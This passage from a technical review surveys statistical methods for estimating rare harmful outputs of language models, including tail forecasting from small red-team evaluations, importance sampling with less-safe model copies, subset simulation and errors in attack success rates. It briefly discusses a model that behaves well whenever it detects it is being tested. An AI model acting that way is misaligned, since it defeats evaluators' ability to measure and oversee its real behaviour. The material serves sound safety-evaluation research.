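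Jones and colleagues also report a figure of 86% in the paper's introduction and in a summary on Anthropic's website. It is the share of misuse forecasts that were within a factor of ten when predicting the risk at 90,000 prompts from an evaluation of 900. The 72% covers all combinations of evaluation and deployment size, including evaluations of only 100 prompts. The 86% shouldn't replace it as a summary of the method, because it describes only one favourable setting.

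A larger evaluation set reduced error more than a shorter forecasting distance. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the average error stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude at every deployment size, while with 100 it ranged from 1.3 to 2.3. But the evidence at long distances is limited. The 100,000 prompts for a question can supply up to nine separate pairs of evaluation and deployment sets when the deployment has 10,000 prompts, but only one when it has 50,000 or more. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of the chance of at least one occurrence in up to 500,000 prompts, but they drew these repeatedly from the same 100,000.

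Much of the error came from which prompts happened to be in the evaluation set. Averaging the forecasts of threshold frequency over many evaluation sets reduced the error from 0.8 to about 0.4, but a developer with one evaluation set cannot do this.

### Fixed sentences in place of harm

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured not harm but the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the answer, or one keyword at the right place in that sentence. Either probability takes a single pass through the model, which made tests on 100,000 prompts feasible. To get a true harm rate for each prompt, an evaluator has to sample many outputs and judge them. But a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many other ways, so the fixed sentence can be extremely unlikely even when a harmful answer is not.

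The fixed-sentence probabilities in the plots go down to about 10⁻⁴⁰. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast of 10⁻³⁰ for a true value of 10⁻²⁵ counts as a large error, even though the difference would have no practical effect in any deployment. The errors in the first row of the table therefore mix cases that matter for safety with cases that don't, so they are hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy for real harm.

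In one experiment, the team sampled 100 or 500 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted the outputs that contained the keyword anywhere. Forecasts of the highest probability in deployment were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of 3. When some deployment prompt reached a probability of one half but no evaluation prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. This is better evidence than the fixed-sentence tests, although a keyword is a cruder test than a judge and the largest deployment had only 10,000 prompts. The probabilities were also much higher than in the fixed-sentence tests, and there is less room for error in orders of magnitude near a probability of 1.

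Angell and colleagues used judged harm throughout and estimated elicitation probabilities with their own sampling method. They randomly split 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). They forecast the chance that at least one of n deployment prompts has an elicitation probability above τ as 1 − F(τ)^n, where F(τ) is the fraction of evaluation prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ. They report that the forecasts closely matched the results on the deployment set at several thresholds.

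This forecast does not extrapolate, and Angell and colleagues say that they don't rely on the limits of extreme value theory. The formula gives a 90% chance that some deployment prompt exceeds a threshold just below the highest evaluation probability, but zero chance that one exceeds a threshold just above it. Yet the riskiest of all 7,725 prompts has a 70% chance of falling in the deployment set, so an event with a forecast probability of zero happens in most random splits. The split also put paraphrases of nearly every request in both sets, so the forecast was tested on new wordings of familiar requests, with a deployment set only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set.

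### Why a straight-line forecast misses

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the Gumbel-tail forecast into three parts.

The first is noise from the chance positions of the ten highest scores. Its distribution differs between models only in the scale of the tail. The i/(m + 1) rule makes the fitted line slightly too steep on average, which raises the forecast. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues, who found that their forecasts were more often too high than too low. Other positioning rules remove this bias but don't reduce the noise.

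The second part of the forecast error comes from curvature. If the true tail is lighter than exponential, the scores level off below the line, so the forecast is too high. If the tail is heavier, the scores rise above the line, so the forecast is too low.

The third part arises when the evaluation set contains no example of some rare, risky kind of prompt. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual style of attack that works well. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten.

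Forecasts on real prompts erred in the same direction. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the evaluation had 250 prompts, the deployment had 2,050, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Noise is unlikely to explain why the forecasts were too low for all 11 models, especially since it tends to push forecasts up.

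### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

A better forecasting method cannot account for kinds of prompts missing from the sample, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation part and a large deployment part, use results on the evaluation part to forecast those on the deployment part, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. Forecasting at deployment also requires only a small evaluation set.

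A model can satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of a training step that would raise a prompt's risk score.

In one test, a small language model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training that simply lowered the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps. Training cut the error there by a factor of 14, about the same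 as ordinary reward training (15). After a further correction fitted to the training tasks, the factors were 52 and 26 respectively.

Most of the gain in the password game may have come from training squeezing the scores together, which shrinks any forecast error. Training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the narrower spread in a later version of the game, the main method's improvement factor fell from 185 to 0.20, worse than no training. They treat this adjustment as one of several possible diagnostics. A gentler method, which limits how far the scores may move, had a smaller gain but kept most of it after the adjustment. Its factor fell from 4.4 to 3.5 in the password game and stayed at 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

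The gentler method gives better evidence that training can straighten a tail. But it needs a large training set that contains the rare kinds of prompt, so it protects against kinds the developer already knows about and can sample.

### Forecasting over many attempts

An attacker can also retry one prompt, and here the forecaster extrapolates over attempts instead of prompts. By Singh and Singh's theorem, these forecasts too depend on an assumed shape. The usual choice is a beta distribution for the elicitation probabilities, with density proportional to p^(c−1)(1 − p)^(d−1). The number of harmful rollouts per prompt then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the forecaster picks the c and d that make the observed counts most likely. The chance of no harm in k attempts is

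R(k) = Γ(c + d)Γ(d + k) / (Γ(d)Γ(c + d + k)) ≈ k^(−c)·Γ(c + d)/Γ(d),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k only c affects the rate of decline, and c depends on how many prompts have elicitation probabilities close to zero.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested this on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. They fitted the model to a small part of the data, at most about 100 attempts per problem, and predicted the success rate for up to 1,000 attempts. Its predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, one of which fits a straight line to logarithms and often predicted success rates above 100%. They also gave more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes, since easy problems provide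 little information about c.

A beta distribution assigns zero probability to prompts that never produce the behaviour, so the fitted R(k) always approaches zero as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate this with a set in which half the problems have a 30% success rate on each attempt and half are impossible. The true success rate levels off at one half as attempts increase, but with few attempts per problem the fit cannot separate impossible problems from hard ones, and the forecast is too high. Their bootstrap intervals measure only sampling noise. With more data, the forecast converges to the value for the best-fitting beta distribution, which they note may differ from the true value.

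*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to attacks on chatbots, with a judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. Its preferred forecast multiplies the observed failure rate after n attempts by (n/N)^c to predict the rate after N. If 40% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and c is 0.4, about 16% should still fail after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

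They also show that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues derive confidence intervals from the uncertainty in c and d, and warn that both values may change with a different set of requests. Their results also come from fairly easy cases. In the setting they use to check their fitting method, c is 0.4 and d is 4, so attempts succeed 9% of the time on average.

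### Whether to extrapolate

None of these tests came near the scale of a large service, and the longest ones gave no intervals.

| Work | Longest extrapolation tested | Interval for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, fixed text or keyword | 100 to 90,000 prompts (900 times) | None |
| Jones and colleagues, sampled outputs | 100 to 10,000 prompts (100 times) | None |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | 44 to 891 prompts (20 times) | None; intervals for some improvement factors |
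| Feng and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 attempts (10 times) | Yes, if the beta shape is right |
| Kazdan and colleagues | About 100 to 1,000 attempts (10 times), more from smaller samples | Yes, for sampling noise |
| Angell and colleagues | About 2,300 to 5,400 prompts (2.3 times) | None |

The case for extrapolating is that a developer has to decide whether to release a model and will use some estimate of the risk either way. Without a forecast, that estimate is often the worst result in the test, which is a poor forecast of the worst case in deployment. If a deployment has 100 times as many prompts as the evaluation, there is a 99% chance that its riskiest prompt is riskier than any the evaluator tried. A distribution-free bound avoids this problem but requires a much larger sample. The evaluator needs about 300,000 prompts to bound the elicitation probability that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds.

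Some decisions need only a rough estimate. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks on a fixed budget. They chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two models' true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

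The objection to these forecasts is that they assume the tail stays straight beyond the sample, which the sample cannot test. Ten points could lie on a perfect line whether the tail stays straight or bends sharply at one prompt in 10,000. An evaluator can check the method by forecasting the result of a large test from a small part of it, as all these experiments did, but success supports only forecasts that extrapolate about as far. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but going from 1,000 prompts to 90,000 spans about two orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 to a billion spans six. Kinds of prompt too rare for any of these experiments would also first appear in the four untested orders of magnitude.

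Kinds of prompt missing from the sample can only make the true risk higher than the forecast. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to investigate or delay, even though noise will cause some false alarms. A low forecast is much weaker evidence, because it would be just as low if the evaluation had missed a dangerous kind of prompt that occurs in deployment.

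## Experiments that make rare harmful outputs easier to sample

An evaluator can make rare harmful outputs more common, sample them, and then correct for the change, rather than extrapolating from common outcomes. Importance sampling does this by drawing outputs from a substitute distribution in which harm is frequent and weighting each one to correct for the difference from the model's original distribution.

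Write f(y) for the probability that the model under test gives output y to some prompt, and g(y) for the probability that the substitute gives it. The elicitation probability p is the sum of f(y) over all harmful outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(y) gives

p = Σ f(y) = Σ g(y)·w(y), with w(y) = f(y)/g(y),

where both sums run over the harmful outputs. The evaluator therefore draws n outputs from the substitute, adds up the weights w(y) of the harmful ones and divides by n. If the substitute produces some output 1,000 times as often as the model does, each occurrence counts for a thousandth. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated tests, as long as the substitute can produce every harmful output that the model can.

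The variance of the estimate is

(1/n)·[Σ f(y)²/g(y) − p²].

The relative error would be zero if the substitute produced only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the model, because every weight would then equal p. Nobody can build that substitute without already knowing p. If the substitute instead produces harmful outputs at a rate s, still in the right proportions, each one has weight p/s. The relative error with n outputs is then √((1 − s)/(sn)), the same as for plain sampling of an event with probability s. At p = 10⁻⁶ and s = 1/2, 1,000 outputs give a relative error of 3.2%, which plain sampling would need a billion outputs to match.

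In practice, weights can vary enormously for long outputs. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight is therefore a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared relative error of a single weight is then e^1.8 − 1, or about 5, for 20 tokens, and e^18 − 1, or about 66 million, for 200 tokens. At 200 tokens, the advantage over plain sampling may be gone.

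### When the substitute misses a kind of harm

The variance formula sums over all harmful outputs, but the evaluator can estimate the variance only from those that appear in the sample. Suppose a model produces harm in two ways, with a total probability of 10⁻⁵.

| Kind of harm | Probability in the model | Probability in the substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
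| Instructions inside a story | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 800 |

A sample of 1,000 outputs from the substitute will contain about 500 sets of direct instructions and almost certainly no stories. The estimate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁶, with a 95% interval from 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, although the true value is five times higher.

The method is still unbiased in this example. About one test in 100,000 will include a harmful story, whose weight of 800 raises the estimate to 0.8, and on average this offsets the low estimates from the other tests. The true standard error is about 0.0025, which is 40,000 times what the evaluator would calculate. The usual warning signs are absent because the observed weights are all equal and the estimate settles quickly as the sample grows. If the substitute could never produce the harmful stories, even an unlimited sample would give 2 × 10⁻⁶.

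A common safeguard, defensive mixing, draws a fixed share of the outputs from the original model. With a share of one tenth, no weight can exceed 10, so a single output can no longer ruin the estimate. But a test of 1,000 outputs still has less than a 0.1% chance of including a harmful story. If a kind of harm does not appear, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/100 on its rate, because only about 100 of the outputs come from the original model. Importance sampling improves precision for the kinds of harm that the substitute produces often. For other kinds, it gives no better guarantee than the outputs from the original model would give alone.

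A lower bound is easier to get. The estimate is never negative and its average never exceeds the true probability, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of tests. An evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate, no matter how poor the substitute is.

### Early tests on single tokens

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested these ideas on very small language models, with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They drew the inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.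 They allowed each method about 65,000 model runs. The brute-force estimates came from 4.3 billion runs, in which a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would still be expected to be the top choice only about four times.

Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs. One raised the probability of each input token separately, according to its average effect on the target. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, which let it account for combinations of tokens, and it did better on the larger models. Two further methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations without looking for any input that produced the target. The better of the two split each activation into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and paired every first part with every second part, so n runs gave n² artificial cases.

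Importance sampling was the most accurate, and activation extrapolation came second. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which carries an infinite penalty under the scoring rule, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator who doesn't know any true probabilities could not make this adjustment, so all the methods scored better than they would in practice.

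Their scoring rule also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a different rule, which gives a finite penalty for estimates of zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates. On small models, the best method depended on that choice, and methods that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized more.

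Despite these results, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues for more work on activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Its example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. ARC's main practical concern is a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. If red-teamers cannot find the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, importance sampling would give an estimate of zero.

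### A less safe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues studied complete answers instead of single tokens, and used a judge to score them for harm. They first sampled answers to 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. For each query, they compared one answer made by choosing the model's most likely token at every step with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

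| Model | Queries with a harmful top-choice answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per query. The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge, since a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag 63% of queries.

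For importance sampling, the substitute was a copy of the same model, modified to refuse less often. Angell and colleagues adjusted how strongly to modify the copy, how far to blend its token probabilities with the original's, and after how many tokens to let the original model write the rest. The last setting limits the weights, because only the tokens before the switch contribute a ratio. Blending ensures that the substitute can produce everything the original can, but it limits the weights less tightly than mixing whole outputs does. With a one-tenth share for the original at every token, the weight of a 20-token opening could still reach 10²⁰. Angell and colleagues tuned the settings on a tenth of the queries and then used one substitute per model for all the queries.

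They report that the reweighted estimates matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also did at least as well as plain sampling at measuring how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to leading questions. Its advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

The agreement is good evidence for probabilities well above one in 10,000, but not for lower ones. The brute-force estimates used 10,000 answers per query, so at a probability of 10⁻⁴ each estimate rests on about one harmful answer. The comparison also left out every query whose brute-force estimate was zero, which the table shows was about a quarter of the queries for Llama 3.1 8B and four fifths for Olmo 3 7B. Evaluators most need a better method for these queries. Leaving them out also distorts the remaining comparison, because a query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a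 10% chance of staying in, and if it does, its brute-force estimate is at least ten times too high.

Some of the published estimates lie far below this range. For one request about demeaning a person because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹². Checking that figure to within 10% by sampling Phi-4 directly would take about 20 trillion answers. The estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the substitute wrote harmful answers in a style that Phi-4 almost never uses and missed a style that Phi-4 uses more often. We can't tell which from the estimate alone. A simple rewording of the request had an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻³. For Qwen2.5 7B, the estimate for the original request is exactly zero, which most likely means that none of the sampled answers was harmful, not that harm is impossible.

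The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't apply it to most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested only single-turn queries and models that don't reason at length before answering. Long reasoning would add many more tokens, and therefore many more ratios unless the method switched to the original model early.

### Extrapolating from the less safe copy

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe copy of the model but do not reweight its outputs. Their method, logit path extrapolation, takes a weighted average of the two models' logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. The weight on the original model ranges from 0 (only the less safe copy) to 1 (only the original). They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at weights where compliance is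 fairly common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extend the line to a weight of 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

Logit path extrapolation was tested on a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with 200 harmful requests. The task was to take the requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

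That saving applies to sorting prompts by risk, although the summary of the work describes it as a saving in estimating "how often" the model complies. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the riskier group gets a higher estimate than one from the safer group. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too low.

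The rates themselves are likely to be much less certain. Suppose the compliance rate falls from 30% at a setting of 0.4 to 1% at 0.6. A line through these two points gives a rate of about 10⁻⁵ for the original model. If the second rate is 2% instead, the estimate rises to about 9 × 10⁻⁵. With 100 rollouts per setting, the difference between 1% and 2% is a single output. Fitting more points would reduce this noise, but Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere, and they give no uncertainty intervals.

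Their method also beat importance sampling, but the comparison used a simpler version of importance sampling than Angell and colleagues did. It drew all the samples from the less safe copy, without the blending, early switch or tuning that keep the importance weights under control.

A good ranking of prompts may be enough to decide which ones need a larger test. An evaluator could use the method to choose a few hundred prompts out of many thousands and then sample many outputs from each.

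### Learning which inputs fail

An evaluator can also change the distribution of prompts without changing the model. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for school mathematics problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. They wrote nine problem templates with slots for names and numbers, and each template had about 100,000 possible versions. They counted a failure when the majority of several answers to the same problem was wrong.

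Failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The cross-entropy method uses this concentration to build a substitute distribution.

1. Start with every value of every slot equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems and keep those that the model gets wrong.
3. Weight these failures to undo the current sampling distribution, and calculate how often each value appears among them.
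4. Move each slot's probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies.
5. Repeat ten times, mix the result with the original distribution, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

Each round moves the probabilities only a tenth of the way, so after ten rounds every value keeps at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original probability. This and the mixing in the last step make it much harder to miss a kind of failure than in the example with harmful stories.

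The savings varied widely. The method did best with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit, where it needed 156 times fewer problems than plain sampling for an equally narrow interval. For the other combinations of model and template, the largest saving was about 17-fold, and several showed almost none. The saving depended on how concentrated the failures were. On the fruit problem, it was 156-fold when each majority vote used 16 answers but only about 1.1-fold when each used four, because larger votes remove more of the scattered mistakes and leave the systematic ones.

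Kim and colleagues attached a 99% interval to each estimate and checked its coverage on 100 repeated samples. Their reference value came from a billion draws from stored answers, making it the most precise in any of these experiments. But they counted a saving only for settings whose intervals contained the reference value at least 98 times out of 100, and then reported the best of those settings. An evaluator who runs a single test can't choose settings this way.

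The lowest failure rate above zero was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, so the experiments did not reach five nines (a failure rate of 10⁻⁵). For templates with no failures, Kim and colleagues report an exact upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is the 99% bound for a million independent tests. But their draws reuse stored answers to about 100,000 problems, which provide less information than a million independent tests, so the bound is probably too low.

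To apply the method to red-teaming, evaluators would need to build prompts from templates and know the probability of each version. More generally, Wu and Hilton point out that any search for attacks can supply a substitute distribution if the evaluator can calculate the weights. Most red-team prompts come from people or programs that don't assign a probability to each prompt, so they can't be reweighted.

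### Reaching a rare outcome in steps

Subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate the failure probability of structures, needs no substitute distribution. It uses a graded score and a series of rising thresholds. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are the events that the score passes each threshold in turn, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁)·P(F₂ given F₁)·…·P(F_m given F_(m−1)).

An evaluator can estimate a probability of one in a million as a product of six probabilities of one in ten, each of which a modest sample can estimate. In a typical version, the evaluator draws 1,000 prompts, scores the responses and sets the first threshold so that the worst 100 pass it. Each of those 100 prompts then starts a chain of small random changes. The evaluator keeps a change only if the new response still passes the threshold, and uses an acceptance rule that preserves the original relative probabilities of prompts.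 After nine steps per chain, there are again 1,000 prompts, and the 100 with the worst responses set the next threshold.

With 1,000 independent outcomes, the relative variance of an estimated probability of one in ten is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Over six levels the variances add up to about 0.054, so the relative error is about 23%. Plain sampling with the same 6,000 outcomes has a relative error of about 1,300% at p = 10⁻⁶. Of such samples, 99.4% would contain no harmful output, and the rest would give estimates at least 167 times too high. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million outcomes to reduce its relative error to 23%.

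The 23% error does not account for correlation between successive prompts in a chain, which resemble each other and so provide less information than independent ones. If the ten prompts in each chain provided only as much information as 2.5 independent ones, the error would be about 43%, still far lower than with plain sampling.

Subset simulation can also miss a kind of harm. It works when the search can reach very bad responses through moderately bad ones. If some prompts produce a disaster while all similar prompts produce harmless responses, no chain is likely to reach them, and the other kinds of harm will set the thresholds. A yes/no judge doesn't provide the intermediate scores the method needs.

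### RareTrap

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to language models with a system called RareTrap. RareTrap needs only prompts and responses, so it also works on commercial models. It samples from an artificial population of prompts, making each one by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate. A small change in the numbers gives a slightly different prompt, which the chains in subset simulation require.

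The experiments measured overly long and repetitive responses rather than harmful content. These were responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost without end, both of which waste computing power. For OLMo 3 7B, the length thresholds were 479, 992 and 20,000 tokens, and 38.5% of the final sample reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%, from 2,800 responses. Its relative error, ignoring correlation, is about 14%, compared with 30% for plain sampling with the same number of responses. At such rates, the method reduces the number of responses needed for the same precision by at most a factor of five. The lowest estimates were a few in 10,000, including 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for over-long responses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort.

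Eshra and colleagues ran the method five times in each of four settings and compared the results with plain sampling. In every setting, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range these comparisons cover. They also note that tied scores can bias the estimates, which matters here because every response that reaches the length limit has the same length.

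They warn that the rates don't estimate how often these behaviours occur in deployment, since real users don't send random strings of tokens. The rates depend heavily on the population, which changes with the choice of surrogate. For one Nemotron model, 54.5% of responses were over-long when the model served as its own surrogate, and 0.9% with a different one. Technical settings also affect the rates, partly by changing the population. With Qwen3 14B as its own surrogate, the estimated rate of over-long responses was 0.3% with 200 random numbers per prompt and 1.3% with 400. With 100 random numbers, the method produced no estimate after six levels and 5,500 responses.

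Two related methods apply the same idea inside the model. Parulekar and Liu use rising thresholds on a small model's internal activations, which vary continuously, so they avoid the difficulty of making small changes to text. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and regularly shift sampling effort towards partly written outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event. They report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety-related tasks. This method doesn't need a less safe copy of the model, but a harmful answer with an opening that looks harmless would still get little of the sampling effort.

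### How far the methods have been checked

| Work | Access needed | Rarity checked | Reference | Interval for each estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Model weights | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, single tokens | 4.3 billion runs | None |
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | About 10⁻⁴, judged harm | 10,000 outputs per query | None |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Logits of the model and a less safe copy | About 10⁻⁵, order of prompts only | 100,000 outputs per prompt | None |
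| Kim and colleagues | Responses, and prompts built from templates | About 10⁻⁴, wrong answers | A billion draws from stored answers | 99%, with coverage checked |
| Eshra and colleagues | Responses only | Four settings within reach of plain sampling | Plain sampling with exact intervals | None; five repeat runs in the four settings |

The methods have been hardest to check on very rare outputs, where they would be most useful. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that when outputs are too rare for plain sampling to be practical, it is also impractical to compute a reliable reference value to compare estimates against. Its tests therefore rely mostly on stand-ins with accurate reference values, such as whether particular tokens appear in an output.

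Stand-ins can show that the weights and the arithmetic are right. They are weaker evidence that a substitute covers every kind of harm, because a chosen token is easy to recognise, while a harmful answer can take many forms. An evaluator can test coverage more directly by building two substitutes in different ways and comparing their estimates for the same prompt. If the estimates differ by far more than their standard errors, at least one substitute is missing something. Even if the estimates agree, both substitutes may have missed the same kind of harm.

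## Errors from prompt choice, repeated prompts and judges

A confidence interval covers only the variation an evaluator would see if they repeated the same test with fresh draws. It leaves out errors shared by every repetition, such as a judge that keeps mistaking the same harmless answers for harmful ones. The interval can also be far too narrow if the evaluator treats related outputs as independent.

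### Many rollouts from few prompts

Suppose an evaluator draws m prompts at random, takes k rollouts from each, and reports the share of harmful outputs among all mk. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of such an average for agents that attempt each of several tasks many times. The same derivation works for prompts. For a prompt with elicitation probability p(x), the share of harmful rollouts has variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/k. The probabilities themselves also vary between prompts, with a variance of τ². Averaging over m independent prompts divides both parts by m:

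variance = (τ² + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/k) / m.

Since E[p(x)²] = p² + τ², the expected value in this formula is p(1 − p) − τ², and the variance becomes

p(1 − p)/(mk) · [1 + (k − 1)ρ], with ρ = τ²/(p(1 − p)).

The part before the brackets is what the variance would be if all mk outputs were independent. Survey statisticians call the part in brackets the design effect. The correlation ρ is 0 for model A, where every prompt is equally risky, and 1 for model B, where each prompt either always or never elicits a harmful output.

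If 1% of prompts produce harm in 10% of rollouts and the rest never do, the harm rate is 0.1% and ρ is about 0.1. With 100 prompts and 100 rollouts each, the design effect is 10.8, so the 10,000 outputs give about as much precision as 925 independent ones. The standard error is 0.104 percentage points, which is larger than the harm rate itself, while the formula for independent outputs gives 0.032. Unlimited rollouts from the same 100 prompts would reduce the standard error only to 0.099, because τ²/m does not depend on k.

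The result of this test depends mostly on how many of the 100 prompts are risky. The probability that none are is 0.99^100, or 37%, and in that case all 10,000 outputs are harmless. The rule of three applied to 10,000 outputs then gives an upper bound of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. In another 37% of tests, exactly one prompt is risky and produces about ten harmful outputs. The estimate is then about right, but only by luck, since a second risky prompt would have doubled it. Over all possible tests, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval that treats the outputs as independent contains the true rate only about 42% of the time.

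A valid upper bound on the harm rate must be based on the number of prompts, however many rollouts the evaluator took. If none of 100 prompts produces harm, the bound is about 3/100, because the sample could have missed a small share of prompts that always elicit harm. When some prompts do produce harm, the evaluator can estimate the standard error by computing the share of harmful rollouts for each of the m prompts and dividing the standard deviation of these shares by √m. If one prompt in 100 produces ten harmful outputs in 100 rollouts and the others produce none, the result is 0.1 percentage points, close to the true standard error. An evaluator who needs only the harm rate does better to draw 10,000 prompts once each.

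Prompts can come in clusters too. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 8,877 adversarial prompts in Chinese. The team derived two base queries from each of 269 points in a safety policy, then transformed each query by up to 21 methods to produce the prompts. If prompts about the same point tend to succeed or fail together, the number of independent draws is closer to 269 than to 8,877.

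### What an attack success rate measures

Correct standard errors do not fix an estimate based on prompts from the wrong population. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 22 interviews with practitioners, describes red-team prompts as designed to provoke failures, unlike datasets that record what people naturally do. The attack success rate, which is the share of such prompts that succeed, therefore does not measure the rate of harm in use.

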